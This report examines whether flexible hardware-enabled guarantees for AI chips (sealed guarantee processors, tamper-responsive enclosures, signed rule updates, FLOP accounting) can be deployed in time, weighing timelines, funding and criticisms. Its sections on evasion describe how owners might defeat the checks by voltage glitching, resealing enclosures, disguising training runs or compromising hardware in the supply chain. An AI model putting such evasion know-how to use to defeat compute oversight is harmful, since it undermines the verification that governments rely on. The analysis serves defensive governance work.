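# Can flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for AI chips be built in time?

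## What flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security system for AI chips, the specialized processors, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs, that companies use to train and run AI models. It adds a small processor that checks the chip's work and a casing that protects both the chip and the processor from tampering. The owner of a data center could then prove to a regulator or a rival government that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without showing anyone the model or the data. The system could also block a run that broke the rules. It is called "flexible" because the parties in charge could change the rules on chips already in use.

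FlexHEG is the most ambitious of the hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware (the low-level code built into a device) that help to verify or restrict what people do with the chip. The main documents on FlexHEG, from August 2024 and April 2025, describe a design that nobody had yet built in full. Whether anyone can build it soon enough to matter depends a good deal on what the hardware has to do.

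### Why regulators look at chips

Governments that want to influence AI development have few things they can physically control. Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and share, and so is the finished model, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make computing power easier to govern. Outsiders can detect a large cluster, because it fills a building with thousands of chips and draws a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer. Analysts can count the chips and the operations they perform. Finally, very few firms make the chips. According to the paper's figures, which are now a few years old, Nvidia had over 90 percent of data-center GPU design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about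 90 percent of advanced contract chipmaking in 2020, and one company, ASML, made the lithography machines TSMC depended on.

A regulator who knows where the chips are still knows little about what they are used for, though. Cloud companies rent most of them out, and harmful and beneficial models need the same hardware. At most, the code and data differ, and developers keep those secret.

### From chip logs to a sealed processor

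In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check what chips have been used for. At random moments, the chip's firmware would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash of it, a short code that only that exact copy can produce. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their hashes and ask for the transcript that accounts for each one. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

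Catching a violation takes fewer inspections than one might expect. Suppose a rule caps training runs at about 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training computation), and an owner exceeds the cap by another 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 days. The extra work occupies about 3,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, a randomly chosen chip has a 3.8 percent chance of having taken part. In Shavit's proposal, each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip that took part has a 95 percent chance of having logged at least one. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.6 percent chance of exposing the run, and the chance that 63 inspections all miss it is 0.964⁶³, or about 10 percent. Doing 63 inspections every 30 days comes to about 770 a year. Shavit estimates that policing runs of this size across a world stock of ten million faster chips would take about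 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Ideally chips would report their logs remotely by attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a statement about its identity, configuration or work. Shavit didn't think that would be secure against a determined government. An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, but such attacks usually leave damage, so the scheme uses inspectors to look for it. The scheme also detects computation only after it has happened.

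David "davidad" Dalrymple, of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), wanted something stronger. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, sets two requirements. Any practical way around the check must leave the chip permanently useless, and the people who decide the rules must be able to change them without new hardware. An interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, turned these requirements into a first full design.

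A three-part series commissioned by ARIA followed in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. Part II, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering, and the third part covers international agreements. In Dalrymple's original vision, chips would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves and report to nobody. The series relaxes that vision because its authors had come to doubt that early versions could achieve it.

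In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) defines the guarantees mostly by what each party can trust the hardware to do. The owner should be able to rely on it never to leak data or interfere with results, whatever updates come later. The governing authority should be able to rely on it to stop computations that the published policy forbids. The core functions should also work on a machine with no outgoing connection.

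### The parts of the design

The guarantee processor, which the 2024 report calls the "secure processor", sits beside the AI chip and checks its work. Depending on the version, it reads the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic or power draw, works out whether the job satisfies a rule, and signs a certificate. The certificate can reveal very little, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without giving the exact figure. Current chips already do part of this through confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and attests to the software running. FlexHEG extends this to claims about the work itself.

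The guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip's own processors mainly so that outsiders can audit it. A small, simple processor can have a public design without giving away trade secrets, and auditors can scan randomly chosen units and compare them with the plans. For governments that still suspect a backdoor, Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, with the device acting on whatever two of them agree on. The processor doesn't need to be fast by AI standards. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as fast as one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which is enough to recompute a sample of the results.

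Chip designers could build the guarantee processor into a new chip or board (an integrated design), or another firm could add it to existing hardware (a retrofitted one). Integration gives better security and data access. Retrofitting is quicker and needs less help from Nvidia. For outside developers, Petrie and Aarne favor the network interface controller, or NIC, the replaceable component that connects AI chips to the rest of the data center.

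A chip's owner can physically tamper with it, so the chip and the guarantee processor go inside a secure enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps a trace of any interference for an inspector to find. Seals and round-the-clock cameras, of the kind nuclear inspectors use, might be enough. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts immediately. In one design, a sensor measures the resistance of a fine conductive mesh in the walls. If a probe breaks the mesh, the resistance changes and the device erases its secret keys. It can also wreck the AI chip, either with a surge from charged capacitors or by tripping thousands of antifuses, which are tiny one-way switches within the circuits. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power.

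The enclosure also has to let heat out, and an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure could surround a single chip, a tray of chips or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but one break-in exposes many chips, and operators can't readily open a sealed rack to replace a failed part.

An attacker could feed false readings to a guarantee processor that only monitors the AI chip from outside the data path. To address this, a component called the interlock is placed on the data path, so that everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through it. The guarantee processor can then observe the traffic directly and block it, and nobody has to understand or trust the chip's internal workings.

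Encrypting the data that a chip exchanges would slow the chip down. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring chips and 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take roughly 11, 3 and 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, respectively. An interlock in the network interface card (NIC) would take little computing power because it handles only the network traffic, but it would not by itself monitor what neighboring chips pass directly to each other.

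Large training runs also need encrypted links between chips. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train the largest Llama 3 model, and any one of them alone would have seemed to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Under the flexHEG protocol, the operator first declares a map of which chips will send data to which. Each guarantee processor finds its recipients on the map and looks up their public keys, which let it encrypt messages that only those recipients can read. It then generates a random session key for its outgoing traffic and sends each recipient an encrypted copy. Chips outside the declared group can't read the traffic, so an owner can't secretly join two clusters that were supposed to stay separate. The public keys can be looked up in a local table or through an outside authority that has to approve the map.

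The last component is the update process. Consumer devices typically accept new firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. FlexHEG replaces the manufacturer with a group of n parties, at least k of whom must sign. The guarantee processor counts the valid signatures from different members of the group and accepts the update if there are at least k. For example, if the group were five governments and k were four, no single government could loosen the rules for itself or tighten them against a rival. An update can also change the list of signers or the value of k for later updates.

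An owner might decline to install a stricter rule. To prevent that, the device can require a new license every few months and stop working without one. Each license specifies the oldest firmware version the device may run.

### Proving and enforcing

The hardware can be used for verification or enforcement. In verification, the owner can run anything on the chip and proves a claim about what it has done. In enforcement, the chip blocks forbidden jobs. A cap on training size can work either way. Under verification, an owner who exceeded the cap couldn't produce a valid certificate, which would lead the other parties to suspect a violation. Under enforcement, the guarantee processor would block the operation that would take the run over the cap.

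Verification needs only a tamper-evident enclosure, because a party that cheats wants to look compliant (security researchers call this a covert adversary). A broken seal would show an inspector that the party had cheated, and a big training run needs so many chips that someone would probably notice the tampering.

Enforcement has to guarantee how chips will be used in the future, even against an overt adversary, such as a government that has decided to leave an agreement and doesn't mind being detected. The prospect of broken seals wouldn't deter such a government, which would remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chips. The enclosure therefore has to be tamper-responsive, disabling the AI chip before anyone can remove the rules from it. Tamper response is also needed for what Petrie and colleagues call binding commitments, in which owners lock their own chips to a rule for a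 fixed period and can't reverse the decision.

Unlike verification, enforcement also gives whoever writes the rules considerable power over the chip's owner, and that power is easy to use. Neither method can detect intentions. If someone uses a model to look for flaws in software, nothing on the chip reveals whether they mean to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Counting the FLOP behind a model

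Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example is counting all the computation that went into a model. This is harder than it sounds because chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Step | Single running total | Log kept per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A computes | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
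| B receives A's result and computes | B has 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000; B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000; B 1,000; sum 3,000 |

The running total counts A's work twice. The log avoids this by recording which chip's work each number counts. At the start, the operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each interlock takes a new identifier and a count of zero. From then on, all data leaving a chip carries a copy of its interlock's log. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for any chip that appears in both. A log covering a million sources takes up about 30 megabytes, which is very little compared with the data the chips already exchange.

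A developer could still cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it back in as ordinary data, which would hide the earlier training. One remedy is to admit outside data only if its hash matches one that an auditor signed after inspecting the data. Another is to require a delay before chips accept outside data. If chips stop at 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data must be at least three months old, a developer who wants to reach 10²⁷ needs ten restarts and at least 30 months.

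### What "in time" means

Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies planned to build enormous data centers between 2025 and 2030. AI development after 2030 may still use the same hardware and infrastructure, even if the most consequential systems arrive several years later. A chip installed in these data centers without guarantee hardware stays outside the flexHEG system until someone replaces or retrofits it.

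The hardware therefore has to be ready before the chips are installed, which could be years before any government decides it wants an agreement. As of December 2026, the target year of 2027 is less than a month away. Petrie and Aarne also ask that flexHEG be adaptable to different makes of chip at short notice, for countries that don't start cooperating until a treaty is close. The 2027 date is less strict for a tamper-evident retrofit, which could still be added to chips installed before it existed, than for a guarantee processor that has to be designed into the chip itself.

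## The case that they can be ready in time

The people behind flexHEG think it needs engineering more than new science. Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", though they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Two months later, in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, written for a wider audience, Nora Ammann (one of those colleagues) and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) also called the plan ambitious but technically feasible. But "some variant" could mean a sealed rack that lets an inspector confirm a FLOP count, or a chip that keeps enforcing a treaty against the government that owns it, which is much harder to build.

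Dalrymple argues for feasibility by splitting the design into six smaller problems:

1. a physical perimeter with sensors for every way of breaking in, whether by heat, force or electricity;
2. noise generators on that perimeter, ultrasonic and electromagnetic, to mask any signals that leak out;
3. a mechanism that disables the chip after tampering;
4. a processor that blocks any code the policy doesn't allow;
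5. a way to receive signed rule updates, perhaps every ten minutes, over a link that lets data in but not out;
6. encrypted links between chips, with a way to check what the whole cluster is doing.

In February 2025 Dalrymple said that not all six were completely solved. Dalrymple is very confident about the last three, which are mostly software and cryptography. The argument for physical protection is more general. Every volume has a surface, and signals weaken with distance, so engineers should be able to list all the ways information could escape and block each one. That is a reason to think a leak-proof enclosure is possible, but it doesn't show how long one would take to build. Dalrymple also called physical protection "less clearly possible" than secure software.

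### Cheaper proofs

Dalrymple is confident about the software because of formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification and a computer checks the proof. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a project that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. But verifying even seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Dalrymple wants someone to add Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verify those too, and expects AI to make that kind of work take much less labor.

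Twenty months after the talk, there is good evidence that it has. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where test programs feed a library random input to try to crash it. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, an open standard for processors.

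Besides not crashing, a guarantee processor must never sign a false certificate, accept an update with too few signatures or leak the owner's data. Someone has to state each requirement precisely before a human or an AI can prove that the processor meets it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specification and modeling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. For flexHEG, some requirements would be much harder to specify than others. The rule that four of five governments must sign an update takes a few lines, but defining what counts as a single training run, across thousands of chips and with an owner trying to disguise it, is a research problem.

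The proofs also depend on the hardware behaving as the model describes. An attacker who drills into the casing or disturbs the chip's voltage makes the hardware behave differently, so making verification easier leaves the first three items on Dalrymple's list about as hard as before.

### Parts that already exist

Much of the hardware is also already in data centers. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small RISC-V processors on each GPU to manage it. Some of these make up the GPU System Processor, which can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Nvidia also appears to have formally verified the security logic on these processors. With Nvidia's help, a firmware update might turn them into a guarantee processor, although outsiders would find it harder to audit than a purpose-built one.

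Using the network card (NIC) would require less help from Nvidia. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 already has programmable processors and encryption hardware, and it handles up to 800 gigabits a second. Amazon fits its own network cards in its NVL72 systems (racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips), so a card from another maker can evidently work there. Petrie and Aarne also consider the plug-in module that manages a server. Operators can replace it easily, and it already reads the board's power use. But it sits off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

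Designers of a guarantee processor could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security processors. For the enclosure, they could borrow from devices that protect cryptographic keys. In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware, and nobody had publicly broken them. Engineers would still have to adapt that protection to the size and heat of an AI chip.

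### Software, firmware and licenses

The quickest route uses no new hardware. Confidential computing lets the processors in a server sign a record of the software and data the owner loaded. An auditor who later receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. Petrie and Aarne say Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such training records. The records can help prove what a machine did, but an owner who doesn't want a record can run different software. The records are also probably not secure against a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted access to the machine. Petrie and Aarne think this approach may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. Developers could also use it to test automated rule-checking before the dedicated hardware arrives.

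Firmware is harder to replace than software, because many chips run only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Firmware can also enforce expiring licenses like those flexHEG would use to force updates, an idea called offline licensing. The owner can load the license onto the chip through any channel, so the chip needs no internet connection. Petrie and Aarne take the idea from three 2024 papers: *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers at the Center for a New American Security, and an earlier paper by Petrie. According to Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, the RAND report also covers a mechanism called "fixed set", which restricts a chip's network connections so that owners can't combine chips into large clusters.

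Offline licensing and signed software records are more useful together. A regulator could refuse to renew a chip's license until auditors had received evidence that its recent work followed the rules. An owner who ran unrecorded software would have no such evidence, and the chips would stop when the license ran out. This gives some control over future use without any new hardware. The scheme is vulnerable to physical attack, because a chip without the right protection may accept unauthorized firmware if an attacker applies a voltage pulse while it checks the signature. Outside developers also can't deploy the scheme alone, because the component's manufacturer has to sign the firmware it needs.

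### How long new hardware would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG could be in use within two to four years by retrofit or firmware update, if integration is straightforward. They call ease of integration the main uncertainty. Cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which would be costly to replace. Little has been published on how often operators need to open AI hardware for repairs, which matters a great deal for any plan to seal it. If integration proves difficult, chip designers would have to integrate the components themselves.

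Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding the components to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Based on research by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, they then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chipmaker starts work. The one-year estimate for the design work looks optimistic, because Petrie and Aarne cite reports that major changes to a chip's architecture take about three years, though Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules.

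If a chipmaker started in January 2027, the first protected chips would appear between early 2028 and early 2031, and the changeover would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. A retrofit program started the same month would deliver between early 2029 and early 2031. Even when Petrie and Aarne published these estimates in April 2025, only the fast end of the retrofit range was compatible with their goal of large-scale deployment by 2027.

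The changeover depends heavily on how fast the stock of chips grows. A simple formula illustrates this (it is not the method behind the 2.7 to 3.9 years). Suppose that from a certain date every new AI chip has a guarantee processor, and that owners keep all their old chips. If total computing power doubles every *T* years, the old chips' share after *t* years is

old share = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The second column shows the figures if growth slowed to half that rate.

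| Years after the switch | Old share, doubling every 9 months | Old share, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 40% |
| 2.7 | 8% | 29% |
| 3.9 | 3% | 16% |

At the current pace, then, old chips will make up between 3 and 8 percent of the total by the time Petrie and Aarne expect them to drop out of frontier work. Their share falls only because the total grows, so anyone who gathered them up could still do whatever was possible on the day of the switch. A longer design stage also leaves more old chips. If the stock doubles every nine months, it grows 2.5-fold during a one-year design effort and about 40-fold during a four-year one.

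This complicates the argument for hurrying. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, want the technology ready for the data centers of the next few years because these "will constitute most of the future's AI hardware". If the stock keeps doubling every nine months, those data centers will soon hold only a small fraction of the total. They could still hold most of it if growth slows sharply, which Petrie and Aarne think might happen after 2030, when AI would begin to take a significant share of the world's electricity. A late start therefore does the most harm if growth slows soon after the unprotected chips are installed.

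### People and money

Petrie and Aarne divide the research into four projects for an outside group with a budget of $10 million to $100 million.

| Project | Work | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapt seals, locks and cameras to AI data centers, and test them | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Assess existing network cards (2–4); design an open-source processor (10–40) | 12–44 |
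| Record of the computation | Create a language for describing workloads, with checks (about 20); build translation tools (about 4) | about 24 |
| Automated rule-checking | Check basic rules (4); explore more sophisticated ones (10 or more) | 4 to 14 or more |

The total is about 42 person-years for the basic version and 92 or more for everything. Thirty people, a small team by chip industry standards, could do 90 person-years of work in three years. The projects depend on one another, but the teams could do much of the work in parallel. The total doesn't include combining the four results and getting them to run on real hardware.

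The third project involves the most new research. Before each operation, the chip's software would declare how it was about to change each block of memory. The guarantee processor, located in the network card, would read parts of that memory, recompute a sample of the results and compare them with the declarations. The verified declarations would form a map of the whole computation, which the fourth project's software would check against the rules. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable breakthrough available, because it could check complicated claims without an auditor seeing the model. They also list basic unanswered questions, such as how hard it would be to fake the map if an attacker could falsify the memory readings but not the network traffic. If the approach fails, they would fall back on software that guesses the type of workload from the code and usage patterns.

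AI could now do much of this work, since the third and fourth projects are mathematics and software, and they account for between two-fifths and two-thirds of the person-years. Petrie and colleagues imagine AI systems designing the verification software while other AI systems, given at least as much computing power, look for flaws in it. Progress in AI since April 2025 makes that idea much less speculative. But finishing the software early wouldn't speed up chip manufacturing or the tests of seals in working data centers.

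The plan covers only a tamper-evident enclosure, not the tamper-responsive one that enforcement needs. Petrie and Aarne would make the tamper-responsive enclosure a separate project if a promising design appeared, and they suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better placed to judge it. The estimate of 42 to 92 person-years therefore covers only the easier part of the flexHEG idea.

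Petrie and Aarne also don't want the added hardware to raise the total cost of a data center significantly. Their rough guess is that an increase of 1 or 2 percent would be significant in typical cases, 5 percent if regulation required the hardware, and 20 percent if it had high-level support.

Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year public program costing about $30 million. They don't think industry will do the work in time, because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. The program could follow the DARPA model, with several teams competing, or it could be a focused research organization, a temporary nonprofit set up to solve one technical problem. It would first aim for a mature prototype at technology readiness level 5 or 6 on a nine-level scale, meaning it works in realistic conditions. Companies would then develop the prototype into a product. If the program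 began in January 2027 and chipmakers waited until it ended to start their own design work, the changeover to integrated chips would finish between 2033 and 2037. The proposal calls for involving chipmakers from the first year, which could save up to three years.

### What funders have paid for

The best-documented funding is much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants from a round devoted to this technology. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* also lists the round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest sums were for Earendil ($1.34 million for two projects, on security layers and standards) and Amodo Design ($1.23 million). The University of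 Southern California was to get $512,000 and the company TamperSec $461,000. The fund warned that some grants might fall through. Longterm Wiki, a database of grants, lists a separate 2024 grant of $500,000 from Tallinn to Saturn Data to build flexHEG prototypes.

These sums total about $4.6 million, less than half the low end of Petrie and Aarne's range and about 15 percent of what Ammann and Dalrymple asked for. ARIA commissioned the 2025 reports, but Ammann and Dalrymple made their proposal in a personal capacity, so it doesn't commit the agency.

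Petrie and Aarne mention one existing flexHEG prototype, which measures an AI chip's power use in fine detail. The readings give some idea of what kind of job is running, and an owner can't easily fake them without altering the hardware. But the device works from outside the chip. To count FLOP across a cluster in the way Petrie and Aarne describe, it would also need access to the data passing between chips.

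Petrie and colleagues thought grants would not have to pay for everything, because commercial demand for security would produce many of the parts, as it had with confidential computing. They also expected US export controls to add to that demand. They pointed to the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required certain foreign data centers to protect models even from employees with physical access. In May 2025, the US government announced that it was rescinding the framework, which removed one of the clearest reasons for a company to pay for this hardware early.

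Petrie and colleagues also accept that flexHEG may take too long, as skeptics think. They would fund it anyway, partly because incomplete versions have uses. Rival governments could use even a handful of trusted prototypes to test a model together without either revealing its secrets. Imperfect checks could add to what governments learn from inspections, whistleblowers and spies.

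## The case that they will be late or breakable

Petrie and Aarne, who designed flexHEG, think that governments can probably break into the best secure enclosures available today. The cost of breaking each additional device matters most for a treaty, but they find it hard to estimate. If opening a chip costs more than smuggling in an unprotected one, a government has little reason to try. But the enclosure achieves very little if a government can develop a method once and then apply it cheaply to thousands of chips.

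### Sealing a hot chip

An enclosure could borrow from existing security devices. Researchers have broken an older IBM model, though nobody has publicly broken the current ones. Manufacturers usually keep the defenses secret, so outsiders can't judge them well. FlexHEG would gain little from secrecy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the series, points out that the most likely attackers are the participating governments, which would know how the system worked anyway.

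An enclosure for AI chips also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. If the wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds both, air or liquid has to get through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that releases its heat at the wall. They also suggest sealing in spare chips so that a rack can keep working after a few fail. That would be easier in Nvidia's NVL72, where the chips connect through a hub, than in Google's grids of TPUs (its own AI chips), where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Someone still has to test these design ideas in a working data center.

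*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an August 2024 meeting where specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed such problems. Engineers already have many ways to protect chips from tampering, but nobody had tested them extensively on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerned smart cards and small controllers, which use little power. Chip security has also mostly protected owners from outsiders, but with flexHEG the owner may be the attacker. Laboratory equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper. The report, co-written by Petrie, a proponent of flexHEG, calls for more research and warns that adapting enclosures to AI chips may take substantial work.

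False alarms are another concern in the workshop report. If each tamper-responsive enclosure disabled its chip by mistake only once in a thousand years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still lose about 100 a year, or two a week, and each loss could interrupt a training run.

Early versions of flexHEG would probably rely on confidential computing, which depends on protected areas of a processor called trusted execution environments (TEEs). Research in 2025 and 2026 showed that attackers with physical access can defeat these protections on widely used processors. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, attributes this weakness to low demand. According to the essay, the technology to prevent such attacks has existed for a long time, and Intel dropped one relevant protection because it slowed the chips down. The weakness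 therefore looks fixable, but if customers haven't paid for stronger protection so far, commercial demand seems less likely to produce flexHEG's parts. The LessWrong post *can hardware save us from software* similarly complains that hardware security in general needs a lot of funding and doesn't necessarily bring in much revenue.

Purely cryptographic methods let someone prove a claim about a computation without revealing the data, so they could in principle replace some of this hardware. But they are slow, which *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) gives as one reason blockchain developers use TEEs instead.

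The biggest problem for treaties may be that outsiders can't audit the hardware, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. FlexHEG is meant to address this by combining a small, openly designed guarantee processor with the interlock.

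### Breaking one chip or thousands

Tampering with thousands of chips unnoticed is much harder than breaking one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) separates attackers into companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states. States can defeat the protection on individual chips, but Ansari thinks even they couldn't afford to do this to thousands, one at a time. Ansari therefore recommends tamper-evident hardware, the standard nuclear inspectors use.

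A rough calculation shows that random inspections can expose tampering even if the seals aren't very good. In Shavit's example, a forbidden training run occupied 3,800 of an owner's 100,000 chips. Suppose the owner has tampered with all 3,800, and an inspector who examines one of them notices the tampering only half the time. Each random inspection then has a 1.9 percent chance of exposing the owner, and 120 inspections together have about a 90 percent chance.

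This assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent. If a government learned to open and reseal an enclosure without leaving a trace, inspectors would miss all 3,800 chips however many they examined. This is plausible, since Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken. They recommend adding layers, such as cameras, so that an attacker has to defeat several protections at once. O'Gara and colleagues add that AI chips are useful for only about three years. If each new generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to keep starting again.

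Some violations need far fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie say that a few compromised devices could be enough to run or fine-tune a model against the rules, and that just one may be enough to steal a model from the protected system. With the same half-reliable inspectors, 120 inspections would have a 0.06 percent chance of finding a single altered chip among 100,000. Tamper-evident hardware with inspections is therefore a reasonable way to police large training runs, but it offers little protection against the theft of a dangerous model.

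A government could also compromise the hardware before anyone installs it. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because one hidden flaw could spread through a whole production run. Aarne and Petrie propose that testers examine about one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices carried the flaw, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If 100 did, it would be under 10 percent. The testers would still have to recognize the flaw in a device they picked. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that whoever planted the flaw couldn't just buy the affected batch.

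### Rules that a chip can't check

Even with stronger enclosures, deciding what rules to write would remain a problem. Dalrymple originally envisioned a system in which no authority would even need to know who owned the chips. In an appendix to the first part of the series, Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, explain why this is probably infeasible at first. Besides the problem of intent, nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them while its owner is trying to cheat. Owners would therefore have to share at least some information with an authority.

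The chips would also be hard to trust. A chip that reported to nobody would need almost flawless software, updates and physical protection, and Petrie and colleagues don't think anyone could justifiably believe a chip had these before the technology had been widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections. Inspectors would need a register of owners and locations, which would end the anonymity that Dalrymple wanted.

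The original vision also included a ban on future updates that would add surveillance or a backdoor. To build that in, someone would have to define "backdoor" in a formal language and enforce the definition in firmware that nobody could change. Petrie and Aarne warn that a security flaw in such a fixed layer would be impossible to patch without the users' cooperation. The governments that write the rules might not agree to limit themselves, and some might see binding international rules on their chips as a violation of sovereignty.

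Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to preserve the aim of the idea is to use the hardware only for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and to drop forced updates. This would be easier to engineer, but it would give up the power to hold a government to an agreement it wants to leave. Even with enforcement, that power would weaken over time, because a country that makes its own chips could start producing them without guarantee processors.

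For claims that no program can check, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting an inspector read the detailed records in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember. An AI agent could eventually do this job and report only its conclusion. AI agents have improved a lot since April 2025, but the two governments would still need to agree on one they both trust.

A rule that chips can check may also fail to limit what a model can do. Ansari lists several ways to make a model more capable without exceeding a cap on training computation. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent as much computation as the original training. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, or use more computation each time the model answers. Updatable rules would help with some of this, if governments could agree on the updates quickly enough.

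Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips. The most capable models should therefore stay in large, governable data centers, and their owners could use them to build defenses against weaker models elsewhere. This depends on defenses keeping up, because a model good enough to help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after better models appear.

### Too slow for the window

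Ansari's main argument is about timing. Ansari uses published research to rate the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. Governments could use on-site inspections now. Chip registries and software-based location checks need engineering but no fundamental research. FlexHEG is in a lower category, along with on-chip FLOP counters, cryptographic proofs of training and hardware off-switches. Ansari considers these plausible but finds no working prototypes. They are also the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most.

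The ratings measure published progress rather than difficulty, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Ansari also gives flexHEG's verification a single rating, although a sealed rack with a modified network card is much closer to existing technology than a new processor inside every AI chip. Still, the low rating fits the modest funding and the single power-measuring prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe.

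For hardware built into chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. The total of 5.5 to 8 years is close to the upper part of Petrie and Aarne's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If work began in January 2027, wide deployment would be complete between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Ansari worries that governments may have lost their leverage by then. Governments can require new hardware in AI chips because so few companies make advanced chips, but China is spending heavily to end its dependence on those companies. Training methods that need less communication between data centers are also improving. Startups have used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, and Ansari says it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier.

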